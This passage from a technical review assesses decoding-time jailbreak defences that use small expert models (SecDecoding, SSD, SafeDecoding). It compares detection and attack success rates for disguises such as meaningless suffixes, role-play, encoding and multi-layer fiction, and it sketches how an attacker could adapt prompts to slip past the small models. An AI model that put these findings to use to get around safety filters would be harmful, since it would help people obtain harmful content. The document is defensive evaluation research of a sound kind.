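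The detector caught 99.8% of jailbreaks at first and 94.5% by the last month, with the threshold set so that 0.1% of harmless prompts raised a false alarm. The increase in missed jailbreaks, from 0.2% to 5.5%, is large for a service with many users but much smaller than the collapse that Young found in some guards.

Retraining the detector every week on correctly labelled prompts kept its detection rate at 99.7% over the whole period. The detector did equally well without human labels after the first month. Each week it labelled the new prompts itself, and Piet and colleagues trained the next version as if those labels were correct. This worked because the attacks changed slowly enough for the detector to recognise most of each week's variants.

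Self-labelling did worse when the detector started with less human-labelled data. A detector that started with only one week of it reached 97.3% with weekly retraining, at a looser limit of 0.3% false alarms. With monthly retraining it reached 95.6%, about the same as a detector that was never retrained.

The slow decline partly reflects how Piet and colleagues built the dataset. They created about 3,000 of the jailbreaks by drawing at random from 76 templates, weighted by popularity on a website for sharing them, and inserting a different harmful request each time. Many later attacks therefore reuse a template from the first month. The attackers also knew nothing about the detector and did not try to evade it.

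The retrained detector did much worse on attacks of a different kind, catching only 12% of prompts with GCG suffixes and 9% of those from AutoDAN, neither of which appeared in its training data. These results support the fourth premise less strongly than they seem to, because the detector had learned something different from what a small expert learns. Piet and colleagues trained it to spot jailbreak templates, and they counted a harmful request without a jailbreak as benign. A GCG prompt usually states its harmful request openly and adds a meaningless suffix, so a detector that looks for familiar templates has little to find. A small expert trained on openly harmful requests might do better here. The internal measurements by Zhao, Huang and colleagues also suggest this, since GCG suffixes left the recognition of harm almost intact in the models they studied.

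Retraining on new attacks could work well for an auxiliary pair of small models, because SecDecoding's small expert needs very little training and one new version could serve several target models. Developers should retrain only the expert, since anything both small models learn cancels out.

The harder part would be finding the attacks to train on. An expert that misses an attack would label it harmless, and its successor would be trained on the mistake. Piet and colleagues therefore also built a monitor that judges a prompt by its effect. If an answer looks harmful, the monitor replaces the harmful request in the prompt with ten others and checks whether a 7-billion-parameter model answers those too. Among prompts that had produced harmful answers, the monitor caught 79% of those with GCG suffixes and 51% of those from AutoDAN, while the detector caught 14% and 10%. The monitor is too slow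 and raises too many false alarms to run on every prompt, but it could find new attacks for people to label.

### Whether larger models do better

If larger models recognise unfamiliar attacks more reliably, a defence that depends on models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters is at a disadvantage. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, argue that detecting misuse depends on a model's general ability. They compared five specialised detection products with large general-purpose models that were asked whether a prompt was harmful.

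GPT-4 caught about 87% of both plain harmful requests and jailbreaks, and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless prompts. LLM Guard, one of the specialised products, flagged 80% of the jailbreaks but only 0.2% of the plain harmful requests, so it was evidently responding to the form of a jailbreak. The paper's summary table seems to swap the columns for jailbreaks and plain harmful requests, judging by the paper's breakdown by type of harm. GPT-4 had some advantage because the researchers had used it for the first round of labelling.

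This comparison does not isolate the effect of size, because the general models also differed from the products in training and purpose. Mariaccia and colleagues did not compare them by number of parameters because most of the products' makers do not publish that number.

A follow-up, *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), complicates the argument. It tested 33 specialised and general detection systems and found that, on plainly harmful requests, size hardly mattered if the model had suitable training. The 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard caught 92.7% of these requests and the 8-billion-parameter version caught 94.9%, both with false alarm rates below 1%. A model even smaller than SecDecoding's small expert can therefore learn to recognise plainly harmful requests.

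Disguised requests gave a more mixed picture. Waibl and colleagues also wrapped harmless requests in the same disguises, which shows whether a model is reacting to the harm or only to the disguise. These are the shares of harmful and harmless prompts that two general-purpose models from the same family flagged:

| Disguise | 3B model, harmful | 3B model, harmless | 14B model, harmful | 14B model, harmless |
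|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded text | 78% | 66% | 30% | 24% |
| Less common languages | 74% | 20% | 39% | 0% |
| Role-play, authority and other framings | 92% | 82% | 70% | 21% |
| Meaningless suffix | 95% | 15% | 82% | 1% |
| Request placed among harmless questions | 49% | 15% | 90% | 8% |
| Letters drawn with characters | 14% | 21% | 0.5% | 1% |

The larger model was much better than the smaller one at telling harmful requests from harmless ones when they were framed as role-play or something similar, or placed among harmless questions. It had no such advantage with encoded text or less common languages. The smaller model flagged more of the harmful prompts under most disguises. In role-play and similar framings, however, it flagged 82% of harmless requests as well as 92% of harmful ones, so the 92% is little evidence that it recognised the harmful requests. The figures for harmless prompts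 rest on about 100 prompts per disguise, and it is not known which disguises the two models saw in training.

Across six pairs of related general-purpose models, Waibl and colleagues found that the newer or larger model usually raised fewer false alarms but rarely caught more attacks. The exception was gpt-oss, whose 120-billion-parameter version caught 88.2% of jailbreaks, compared with 67.3% for the 20-billion-parameter version. That comparison is less reliable than it looks, because the smaller version gave no usable verdict on about a quarter of the prompts, and the researchers excluded those prompts.

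False alarms also explain much of the apparent advantage of small guards in Young's results. LlamaGuard-3-1B was more accurate overall than LlamaGuard-3-8B, at 59.9% against 48.4%, and Young suggests that larger guards may be more prone to memorising familiar patterns. But the 1B model flagged more prompts of every kind, and it handled only 64% of the harmless ones correctly, compared with 97% for the 8B model. ShieldGemma-2B also beat ShieldGemma-9B, by 62.4% to 54.7%, but its score varied between 48.6% and 69.3% depending on how Young phrased its instructions, and the 9B model was slightly ahead on the new prompts.

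The comparison closest to the fourth premise is in Piet and colleagues' work, since it gives two models of different sizes the same training and then tests them on later attacks. The smaller one is TinyLlama, the model that SSD uses as its expert. The table shows detection rates at 1% false alarms:

| Detector | Trained on the first month only | Retrained weekly, human labels | Retrained weekly, own labels |
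|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| TinyLlama, 1.1 billion parameters | 93.5% | 99.7% | 94.6% |

When humans supplied the labels, TinyLlama did as well as the larger model. Without retraining, it missed more than three times as many attacks, and its own labels barely helped. A small model can evidently learn to detect jailbreaks it has been shown, but is worse at detecting new ones. TinyLlama is also an older model, and Piet and colleagues used a compressed version of it, so size may not explain all of the difference.

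### When researchers attack small chat models

A guard gives a verdict, but a small expert has to refuse, so tests of small chat models are more directly relevant. Yi, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behind the Tip of Efficiency*, tried plain harmful requests and five kinds of jailbreak on 13 models with fewer than 4 billion parameters. Another model, Llama Guard 3, judged the answers. The table gives attack success rates (ASRs) for several models related to those in SecDecoding and SSD:

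| Model | Plain requests | Average of five jailbreaks | GCG | DeepInception | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.0% | 7.4% | 2% | 10% | 12.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.7% | 23.5% | 18% | 20% | 11.8% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 7.9% | 34.3% | 80% | 28% | 13.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.3% | 41.9% | 80% | 52% | 11.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.8% | 50.4% | 80% | 76% | 21.1% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 63.8% | 35.2% | 72% | 40% | 20.0% |

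Qwen2.5-1.5B is the most telling case because it is the successor to the small base model in SecDecoding's Qwen2 pair. It refused nearly all plain requests but gave harmful answers to about 42% of the jailbreak prompts, even though its safety training presumably used far more than 54 examples. The figure for GCG may overstate the danger to a defence, because Yi and colleagues may have optimised the suffixes against each small model, as the method's official version does. Such suffixes would be harder for that model to resist than suffixes written for a larger target.

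Resistance to one kind of attack is also a poor predictor of resistance to another. MiniCPM3-4B, which is not in the table, gave harmful answers to only 2% of the GCG prompts, but to 62% of the DeepInception prompts and 42% of the prompts with a key word drawn in ASCII art.

Yi and colleagues' detailed results show that the average ASR for jailbreaks rises with model size within the Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 families. This is contrary to their conclusion that small models become safer as they grow, particularly under jailbreak attacks. The rise may be partly because the smallest models fail to follow the more complicated prompts. Yi and colleagues read the answers of TinyLlama and two similar models and often found meaningless text instead of refusals. That would also explain why TinyLlama, unlike the other models in the table, gave fewer harmful answers to jailbreaks than to plain requests.

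A small model can have a low attack success rate (ASR) either because it recognised the attack or because it did not understand the prompt. Both outcomes are safe when the model is used alone. The difference matters in an auxiliary pair, because a small expert that writes nonsense does not reliably push the target towards refusing.

These tests also cannot show whether the models failed to recognise the harm or recognised it and complied anyway. If Qwen2.5-1.5B recognises most of the jailbreaks, a little training on refusals could turn it into a good expert. The original model would also make a good partner for it, because the original still complies.

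### Old techniques in new combinations

The fourth premise would matter less if new attacks were mostly rearrangements of old ones. A defender could then train the small expert on a limited set of techniques and expect it to handle most later attacks. *DoubtProbe* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) supports part of this view. It argues that many jailbreaks keep the original harmful goal and only reorganise the information needed to express it, by using role-play, splitting up the request or presenting it as code. The target must still be able to recover the goal, because otherwise it could not carry it out.

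The slow change that Piet and colleagues measured fits this view, and so do the results of Waibl and colleagues, who systematically combined attack techniques. Their library had 148 building blocks, some of which change how a request is framed and others how it is phrased. They applied these blocks singly, in pairs and in larger combinations to ten harmful requests and one harmless one. The median general-purpose model caught 85% of attacks made with one block, 89% with two and 88% with three or more.

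Adding techniques thus did not make attacks harder to catch, but it raised false alarms on harmless requests from 3% with one block to 23% with three or more. The models may have caught the more elaborate attacks partly because those attacks looked suspicious. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were so few underlying requests.

There is also evidence against this view. The compound attacks in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* combine known techniques, yet they may still succeed. The GCG and AutoDAN prompts that Piet's detector missed were too unlike its training data to count as rearrangements of it.

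Yin and colleagues are pessimistic about detectors trained on known attacks, because the same goal can be repackaged in so many ways. Their own defence uses models of 70 billion parameters or more to rebuild each request in a simpler form and check whether anything important is missing. A model of 1 billion parameters may not be able to recover a harmful goal that these larger models can.

Even if most new attacks reuse old techniques, SecDecoding's small expert currently gains little from this, because its training set contains none of those techniques. The reuse would be a reason to add them, along with harmless prompts in the same disguises. Without the harmless prompts, the expert might learn to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak.

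### From classifying prompts to shifting probabilities

Guard models classify prompts, while an auxiliary pair only shifts the probabilities of the target model's next words. A guard's detection rate could therefore overstate or understate how well a pair of similar size would perform.

Evidence from guard models could be too optimistic about SecDecoding's small expert, because a guard has to answer a direct question about harm, which brings out recognition that might otherwise have no effect. Mariaccia and colleagues examined how general-purpose models responded to prompts that the models themselves had classified as harmful. Claude 3.7 answered up to 30% of them and Mistral Large more than half. Nobody asks SecDecoding's small expert whether a request is harmful, so it may comply with attacks that it would have flagged as a guard.

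A guard can also catch an attack only because the prompt has an odd form, as the 3-billion-parameter model in Waibl's tests often seems to have done. An auxiliary pair would lose this accidental protection if both of its models reacted to the odd form in the same way.

However, a pair can use signs of an attack that are too weak to trigger a guard. A guard that assigns a prompt a 20% probability of being harmful will normally let it through. In the earlier worked example, a small expert with a refusal probability of 0.20 was just able to make the target refuse, because its base model's probability was only 0.10. The pair might therefore stop some attacks that a guard of the same size would miss.

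Attacks spread over a conversation remain largely untested. Young, Piet and colleagues, and Waibl and colleagues all used single prompts, as did the SecDecoding experiments. In Cisco's tests of flagship models, these attacks were far more dangerous than single prompts.

The difference in size between the target and the pair also matters. A disguise is dangerous only if the target understands it and the small models do not. Of the 19 systems that Waibl and colleagues tested, 17 caught fewer than half of the prompts with letters drawn in characters, but such prompts do no harm if the target cannot read the letters either. If the pair stays the same, a more capable target is likely to understand more of the disguises that the pair misses.

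## Results on known attacks and a retest on later ones

In their main experiments, Wang and colleagues took 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, the same 50 that the SafeDecoding team had used. They disguised them with GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR, DeepInception, ReNeLLM and translation, and added the published SAP30 prompts as a seventh attack. All models used greedy decoding. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR) over the seven attacks:

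| Target | Safety training | No defence | SafeDecoding | SecDecoding | Share of successful attacks stopped by SecDecoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | Intact | 68% | 13% | 1% | 99% |
| Qwen2-72B | Removed | 88% | 79% | 8% | 90% |
| Llama3-8B | Removed | 63% | 3% | 3% | 95% |
| Llama3-70B | Removed | 90% | 71% | 12% | 87% |

These are large reductions, given that the small models have between a fifth and a seventieth of the target's parameters. The remaining successes were concentrated in a few attacks. On Qwen2-72B, DeepInception still succeeded in 28% of cases and ReNeLLM in 16%. On Llama3-70B, ReNeLLM succeeded in 26% and PAIR in 20%.

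Wang and colleagues tried three further attacks. ICA, which puts examples of compliance into the prompt, succeeded in 78% of cases on the undefended Llama3-70B and in 2% with SecDecoding. On the same model, SecDecoding cut the success rate of GPTFuzz, which automatically varies known jailbreak templates, from 53% to 7%. DAN was much harder to stop. It succeeded 85% to 97% of the time without a defence and, as already given, 28% to 44% of the time with SecDecoding.

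On Qwen2-7B, DAN prompts had an ASR of 28% under SecDecoding and 18% under SafeDecoding. In the preliminary trial, which used prompts from the same collection, forcing answers to begin with "I'm" gave an ASR of 19%. SecDecoding's higher ASR suggests that its small models often steered the target less than that opening would have.

The SafeDecoding figures in the table are less reliable. On Llama3-8B, SafeDecoding matched SecDecoding's ASR of 3% but reduced the MMLU score from 64.3 to 23.4, about what guessing among four answers would give. It hardly worked on the two largest models. Wang and colleagues trained all the SafeDecoding experts with the same settings, so poor training could well explain both the drop in MMLU on Llama3-8B and the weak effect on the larger models.

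### The target model's own contribution

The first premise limits the argument to attacks that the target would not refuse unaided. A simple equation separates the target's own contribution from that of the steering:

$$\text{ASR with defence} = u\,(1-s) + h$$

Here $u$ is the ASR of the undefended target and $s$ is the share of those successful attacks that the steering stops. The last term, $h$, is the share of all attack prompts that the target would have refused but answers because of the steering. If the small models recognise nothing and have no effect, $s$ and $h$ are both zero and the ASR stays at $u$.

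The main experiments cannot show how much $u$ depends on safety training, because they tested only one version of each target. In an appendix, however, Wang and colleagues also tested the ordinary, safety-trained version of Qwen2-72B. Six attacks appear in both sets of results, which allows a direct comparison of average ASRs:

| Version of Qwen2-72B | No defence | SecDecoding |
|---|---|---|
| Without safety training | 87% | 7% |
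| With safety training | 10% | 1.5% |

Safety training alone worked almost as well as SecDecoding alone, and the two together worked better than either. If SecDecoding's small models had missed every attack, the safety-trained model would still have resisted about nine in ten. The claim that the defence is "only as strong as the small models" is therefore too strict when the target model is well trained for safety. In that case, the small models determine how many of the remaining 10% of attacks the defence can stop.

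Combining safety training with SecDecoding helped most against DeepInception. The ASR was 32% with training alone, 28% with SecDecoding alone and 2% with both. Against PAIR with SecDecoding, the safety-trained version did slightly worse than the other version, with an ASR of 6% rather than 0%. If all 50 requests were used, the difference is only three answers. It could be chance, or the safety-trained model may have refused in words that the judge did not count as a refusal.

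The comparison probably makes the target's training look better than it is. Wang and colleagues made the GCG suffixes for Qwen2-7B, and none of them worked on the safety-trained version, but suffixes optimised for that version might have. The two versions also differ in more than their willingness to refuse, because other developers fine-tuned one of them on their own data.

It is also not entirely clear which version of Qwen2-72B Wang and colleagues used for each result. Their GPTFuzz figures for Qwen2-72B are identical to those for the safety-trained version under every defence that both tables include. Yet the same column lists an ASR of 86% with SafeDecoding, compared with 5% for the undefended model. The column may mix results from two models, and it is uncertain which version the DAN results describe.

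Wang and colleagues attribute the near-zero ASR on Qwen2-7B to the safety signal activating the model's own safety features. But SecDecoding also reduced the ASR by 60 to 80 points on three models that developers had tuned not to refuse, which shows that the defence can work without most of these features in the target. Such models can presumably still finish a refusal once it has begun, as the base models did in the experiments by Qi and colleagues. The decision to refuse then has to come from the small models, and the defence depends on them most with these targets.

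The tests give weaker evidence about the effect of the target's size. Qwen2-7B and the main version of Qwen2-72B differ in both size and safety training. The two Llama targets allow a fairer comparison, and SecDecoding stopped 95% of the attacks that had succeeded without it on the smaller model and 87% on the larger. But the two models come from different releases of Llama 3, and the larger one was easier to attack without a defence. Its undefended ASR for translated requests was 100%, compared with 3% for the smaller model, a gap that is hard to explain by size.

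### A judge that looks for the words the defence promotes

The judge in these experiments checked each answer against the list of refusal phrases described earlier. Most of those phrases, including "Sorry", "As an", "I cannot" and "I'm unable to", also appear on SecDecoding's list of safety tokens, either whole or in pieces. The small expert learned to produce such phrases, so the steering makes the target's answer more likely to contain the phrases the judge checks for.

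A real refusal would normally contain one of these phrases, so the overlap doesn't make the results meaningless. But an answer can contain such a phrase and still comply. In the SafeDecoding experiments, 31 of 250 responses began by refusing and then complied. If SecDecoding's answers did so equally often, the true ASR could be about 12 points higher than reported, because the judge would count those answers as refusals.

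Wang and colleagues stopped the answers after 32 tokens, so a harmful answer to a DeepInception prompt would be difficult for anyone to notice. DeepInception asks for a story with several layers and has the characters reveal the practical steps in the last one, but 32 tokens barely cover the introduction.

The judge also makes the opposite error, counting harmless answers as successful attacks. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, by Mu (2026), calls the absence of a refusal phrase a weak proxy for compliance. One of its datasets contains 330 answers from GPT-4o mini that were not explicit refusals, and human annotators judged only 73 of them to be successful jailbreaks. A phrase list would presumably have counted nearly all 330 as successful. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) also reports that phrase matching agrees poorly with human judgements, and that many attacks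 fail because they fill the answer with irrelevant material.

Both errors can make SecDecoding look more effective than it is. The undefended ASR is too high if the judge counts useless answers as harmful, and the defended ASR is too low if it counts half-hearted refusals as safe. The size of the combined effect is unknown because Wang and colleagues report no manual check of SecDecoding's answers.

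Counting answers without a refusal phrase as successful attacks also distorts the comparison with other defences. Wang and colleagues found that rewording the prompt before passing it to the target often raised the ASR, because the target responded to the unclear wording with a question or a guess at its meaning instead of a refusal. On the safety-trained Qwen2-72B, paraphrasing seemed to raise the average ASR from 9% to 31%, but they acknowledge that much of this increase came from harmless answers. The same problem may explain why SmoothLLM, a defence that garbles several copies of the prompt and compares the answers, appeared to raise the ASR for translated requests on Llama3-8B from 3% to 81%.

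The Llama models often wrote "can't" with an unusual apostrophe, so Wang and colleagues had to add variants with that apostrophe to the list of refusal phrases. Without them, most of Llama's refusals would have counted as successful attacks.

Using a language model as the judge would be better, though not exact. In Mu's comparison of six automated judges, the best agreed with the human labels on 92% of answers in one dataset and 95% in the other. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) compared two common judges on more than five million answers. The two judges' ASRs differed by up to 25 points for some attacks and 24 points for some models. Beyer and colleagues recommend checking about 100 answers by hand for a new defence, because it can change a model's answers in ways that a judge has never encountered and may have trouble with.

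### Fifty requests and one answer to each

With only 50 requests per attack, the measured success rates would be quite uncertain even if the judge made no errors. Beyer and colleagues recommend reporting a confidence interval, which by their method is 0% to 7% for an attack that failed all 50 times and roughly 16% to 42% for DeepInception's 28% on Qwen2-72B. The drop from 100% without a defence to 28% with one is far too large to be chance, but chance could explain small differences between defences.

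These intervals account only for chance in which requests were sampled. Small technical choices add more variation. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against the same Llama model in several reasonable configurations, changing details such as the chat template and the numerical precision. The ASR ranged from 71% to 85% but fell to 47% when they left out the system message.

Greedy decoding is another source of error, and is particularly relevant to a defence that changes probabilities. Under greedy decoding, a narrow success, like the 53% refusal probability in the earlier worked example, looks the same as a near-certain refusal.

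Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, built a program that searches the answers a model could plausibly produce, including quite unlikely ones, for harmful answers that greedy decoding misses. With one set of jailbreak prompts for Llama 3.1, greedy decoding gave a harmful answer to 25% of prompts, while the search found one for 39%. With a different attack, on Qwen 3, the share rose from 13% to 47%.

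The search is more thorough than an ordinary user would be, so these rates should not be expected in normal use. Not every defence fails under it. Lin and colleagues applied the search to a model trained with latent adversarial training, which hardens a model against disturbances of its internal states. They found harmful answers to none of the prompts under default settings and to 2.3% under more permissive ones. SecDecoding's performance under the search would depend on how often its push far exceeds the target's margin, which Wang and colleagues do not report.

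### What the tests of ordinary use left out

Wang and colleagues checked whether the defence harmed ordinary answers. Besides the drop in TruthfulQA scores described earlier, they report that Llama3-8B's average quality score fell from 4.36 to 3.80 out of 5. The five ratings behind the 3.80 average 4.20, so the loss was smaller than the paper suggests. The paper also gives a different defence an average of 5.02, which is above the scale's maximum.

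None of these tests contains many harmless requests that sound harmful. A small expert that reacted to alarming words would have little effect on answers to general knowledge questions, so its over-refusal would go unnoticed. Beyer and colleagues criticise research on defences generally for this omission.

### The retest on reasoning models

In the SafeSpec paper, Xu and colleagues compared their own defence with several others, including SecDecoding. (A different team, whose first author is also named Xu, built SafeDecoding.) The SafeSpec team used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench for six of the attacks and 50 published prompts for H-CoT.

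DeepInception and ReNeLLM also appeared in SecDecoding's own tests. The other attacks were CodeChameleon, which hides the request in code or a cipher; Analyzing-Based Jailbreak (ABJ), which presents it as an analysis task; Attention Shifting, developed for multi-turn conversations; and Mousetrap and H-CoT, which target the model's reasoning. Both target models write out their reasoning before they answer.

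| | Qwen3-32B, no defence | SafeDecoding | SecDecoding, 1.7B pair | SecDecoding, 4B pair | DeepSeek-70B, no defence | SafeDecoding | SecDecoding, 8B pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Shifting | 55% | 46% | 6% | 23% | 48% | 0% | 53% |
| CodeChameleon | 64% | 5% | 6% | 34% | 57% | 28% | 63% |
| DeepInception | 62% | 44% | 57% | 27% | 19% | 0% | 15% |
| ABJ | 70% | 35% | 15% | 30% | 62% | 0% | 57% |
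| ReNeLLM | 62% | 0% | 4% | 24% | 42% | 2% | 46% |
| Mousetrap | 57% | 13% | 6% | 16% | 80% | 0% | 74% |
| H-CoT | 86% | 80% | 62% | 28% | 46% | 30% | 66% |
| Average ASR | 65% | 32% | 22% | 26% | 51% | 9% | 53% |
| Over-refusal (XSTest) | 1% | 20% | 42% | 32% | 3% | 16% | 3% |

The average given here for the 4-billion-parameter pair is the mean of its seven results, whereas Xu and colleagues print 22%, the same as for the smaller pair. Their text also gives the 4-billion-parameter pair's over-refusal as 42%, but their table gives 32%.

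On Qwen3-32B, SecDecoding still stopped about two thirds of the attacks that succeeded without it, and it did better on average than SafeDecoding with its full-size expert. Newer attacks were not always harder to stop. SecDecoding almost eliminated Mousetrap, from 2025, but barely affected DeepInception, from 2023. This is less surprising if Xu and colleagues followed the original training recipe, which apparently includes neither old nor new disguises.

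The steering made the target resist 43 percentage points more of the attacks, but also refuse 41 points more of XSTest's harmless prompts. The steering may therefore have lowered the ASR partly by making the target more likely to refuse anything that looks suspicious. XSTest's prompts are designed to look harmful, so ordinary users would encounter far fewer false refusals. The target's scores in mathematics and science fell by only two to four points.

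The larger, 4-billion-parameter pair cut the ASR for DeepInception and H-CoT by about half compared with the smaller pair, but it did worse on the other five attacks, and its average was no better. If robustness depended simply on the capability of the small models, the larger pair should have done better overall.

SecDecoding had almost no effect on the DeepSeek model. The results were mostly within a few points above or below those of the undefended model. Xu and colleagues recorded similar differences for ordinary speculative decoding, which in theory leaves the answers unchanged. The exception is H-CoT, which succeeded ten more times in 50 attempts with SecDecoding than without it. That might be chance, or the signal might have steered the model the wrong way.

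### Missed attacks or late harm

DeepInception may have succeeded against Qwen3-32B because the 1.7-billion-parameter expert did not recognise a harmful request inside several layers of fiction. The better result with the larger pair fits this explanation, as does the general evidence that small models fail on disguised requests. However, when Yi and colleagues tested models below 4 billion parameters, the larger ones complied with DeepInception more often. The improvement with the larger pair could also have a cause other than better recognition, since a larger base model that complies more readily would leave more room for the expert to diverge from it.

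The difference between 0% on Qwen2-7B and 57% on Qwen3-32B may also partly reflect how much of the answer each team examined, rather than recognition. DeepInception's harmful content comes late in the answer, and SecDecoding's signal has almost vanished by the 100th token. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the answer ended before that could matter. Xu and colleagues do not name their judge or the length of the answers it saw, but a reasoning model needs far more than 32 tokens to reach its answer. This explanation is conjecture, since the targets and small models also changed.

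SafeDecoding's results also weaken the argument that these defences fail because their models are small. Its expert is normally a copy of the target, which here has 32 billion parameters, yet the ASR was still 44% for DeepInception and 80% for H-CoT. Both defences act mainly on the opening of the response, which could be the wrong place to stop these attacks. Alternatively, even a large model may recognise an attack but fail to express that recognition so early in the response.

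Failure to recognise attacks is a poor explanation for the DeepSeek results. The pair used there had 8 billion parameters per model, several times more than any pair Wang and colleagues used, yet it made no clear difference to six of the seven attacks. Stronger evidence is that over-refusal stayed at 3%. An expert that had learned to refuse harmful requests but missed disguised ones would probably have reacted to at least some of XSTest's alarming but harmless prompts. More likely, hardly any safety signal reached the target on any prompt.

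### Steering the reasoning instead of the answer

SecDecoding treats the first token as the start of the answer. In a reasoning model, the first token normally starts the reasoning, and a response that ends in a refusal does not have to begin with "Sorry". *First Token Matters*, by Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), examines DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the draft model in the DeepSeek retest. The model began the vast majority of its responses to harmful requests with words such as "Okay" or "Alright", even when it eventually refused.

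This could switch SecDecoding off. "Okay" is not on the list of safety tokens. If the small base model and the small expert both give it a probability close to one, the divergence $d$ would be near zero, and the rule for ending the defence could apply at the first token. The original training recipe would make this more likely, because a larger model from the same family writes the refusals, and a larger DeepSeek model would normally begin them with reasoning that opens with "Okay". The expert would then learn to refuse without changing its first word.

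No published measurement confirms that this happened. It would explain why both the ASR and the over-refusal hardly moved, but it doesn't easily account for the Qwen3 results. In the examples in Xu and colleagues' paper, Qwen3-32B also begins its reasoning with "Okay", yet SecDecoding worked much better on that model. The Qwen3 expert may have learned from refusals without reasoning, or its base model may have been less certain of the opening. The paper does not give enough detail to decide.

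The model may still recognise a harmful prompt internally when its first word doesn't show it. Yang and colleagues measured how closely the model's internal states aligned with a direction associated with refusal. While the model processed a harmful prompt, this measure stayed partly in line with that of an ordinary chat model from the same family, but it dropped sharply at the first generated token. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) reports that the internal state at the first reasoning token predicts quite accurately whether a model will refuse. SecDecoding uses only token probabilities, which can be nearly identical even when the internal states differ.

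Intervening early in the reasoning can still be very effective. When Yang and colleagues forced the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to begin with a single safety-related token, such as "Safety", the ASR for harmful requests fell from 37.4% to 4.5%. For the 7-billion-parameter model based on Qwen, it fell from 49.2% to 20.1%. Steering the first token can therefore work even though the answer comes later, but it has to promote a word that leads the reasoning towards safety, which a refusal phrase may not do.

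These requests were in plain language, and disguised ones were harder. A fixed phrase about thinking of safety first lowered the attack success rate on the 8-billion-parameter model from 62% to 25% for GCG and from 51% to 30% for WildJailbreak. Yang and colleagues suggest that jailbreaks often change the model's assessment of the request before it writes anything. The phrase worked without a small model to recognise the attack, which again shows how much a target can contribute once its first words change. However, it also raised over-refusal on XSTest from 5% to 22%.

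The next few words matter too. Yamaguchi and colleagues selected prompts on which the same model sometimes refused and sometimes complied, then fixed the first sentence of its reasoning. For a request about identity theft, the model nearly always complied when that sentence began "Okay, so I'm trying to figure out how someone might" and always refused when it began "Okay, so someone is asking me how to". The small expert learns to produce "I'm sorry", so if its influence lasted beyond the first word, it might make "I'm" more likely in the middle of the reasoning, where "I'm" could just as well begin the wording that led to compliance. This is speculation, but it illustrates how steering that works in an answer could backfire in a chain of thought.

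SafeDecoding provides the strongest evidence against blaming the reasoning format. It also acts on the first few tokens, yet it cut the average ASR on the DeepSeek model to 9%, so the format doesn't prevent all such steering. But SafeDecoding doesn't depend on a difference between two small models, and it has no rule that turns it off when they agree. Its success is therefore compatible with SecDecoding having switched itself off.

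### Defences tested by their competitors

Poor setup could produce the same results. Xu and colleagues do not describe how they trained SecDecoding's small expert or which strength they used. Wang and colleagues published settings for Qwen2 and Llama3, which needed learning rates that differed by a factor of 14. An expert trained too gently would barely differ from its base model, which would explain the DeepSeek results even if reasoning played no special role. An expert trained too hard might refuse too much, as the pair for Qwen3 did.

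This possibility is worth taking seriously because the two papers report opposite rankings of the defences on 70-billion-parameter models. In Wang and colleagues' tests on Llama3-70B, the ASR was 12% with SecDecoding and 71% with SafeDecoding. In Xu and colleagues' tests on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, it was 53% with SecDecoding and 9% with SafeDecoding. The targets, attacks and judges were different, so both sets of results could be right. But in both cases a defence did badly when someone other than its inventors had set it up. SafeDecoding also did badly when Zhao and colleagues tested it.

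Teams comparing their own method with others have less reason to tune the others, even in good faith, and the chosen test may also favour their own. Xu and colleagues trained SafeSpec's safety detector partly on requests disguised with DeepInception and on 50 safe prompts from XSTest, though they kept the exact test prompts out of the training data. SecDecoding's published recipe includes no similar training data, so SafeSpec's ASR of 4% on DeepInception doesn't fairly measure how far behind SecDecoding is.

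In the retest, SecDecoding slowed Qwen3-32B to 0.61 times its normal speed and the DeepSeek model to 0.57 times. The faster version of SecDecoding, which uses the small expert as a draft model and seems to add probabilities instead of logits, should have been much quicker. Xu and colleagues therefore probably ran the standard version, so adding probabilities instead of logits is unlikely to have caused the failure.

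### Attacks that adapt to the defence

Both teams tested SecDecoding with attacks that were not designed against it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences and achieved ASRs above 90% against most of them, although the original evaluations of most had found rates near zero. One of the 12 was RPO, which adds an optimised safety instruction to the prompt. The average ASR against RPO was 31% in the SafeSpec comparison on Qwen3-32B, while an adapted attack reached 98% in Nasr and colleagues' tests.

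Someone adapting an attack to SecDecoding would look for prompts that make the target comply while the two small models still agree. An attacker who knows which small models the defence uses can do much of that search without sending anything to the target, provided those models are publicly available. A larger or better-trained pair might make such prompts harder to find, but neither paper tested how hard they are to find now.

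## Designs that rely less on small models' recognition

Several recent designs look for harm in the target model's internal states or the text of its answer, rather than relying on a small model's reading of the prompt. Another exploits how easily small models are deceived. Many of these designs still include a small model but use it for a different task.

### The same small expert with a different trigger

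The design closest to SSD is Neuron-Guided Safe Decoding (NGSD), from *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (Shen, Lv and colleagues, 2026). It uses the same small experts as SSD, trained in the same way, but changes when and how strongly they steer.

Before answering, the target model rates the prompt for severity, actionability, evasion and targeting. If the combined score is above 5 out of 10, the steering strength is 0.9, and otherwise it is 0.1. During the answer, NGSD measures how far the target's predictions $p$ differ from the expert's predictions $p'$ at each token and adds the result to a running total that slowly leaks away:

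$$I_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \left|p_t(i) - p'_t(i)\right|, \qquad v_t = \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{\tau}\right)v_{t-1} + I_t$$

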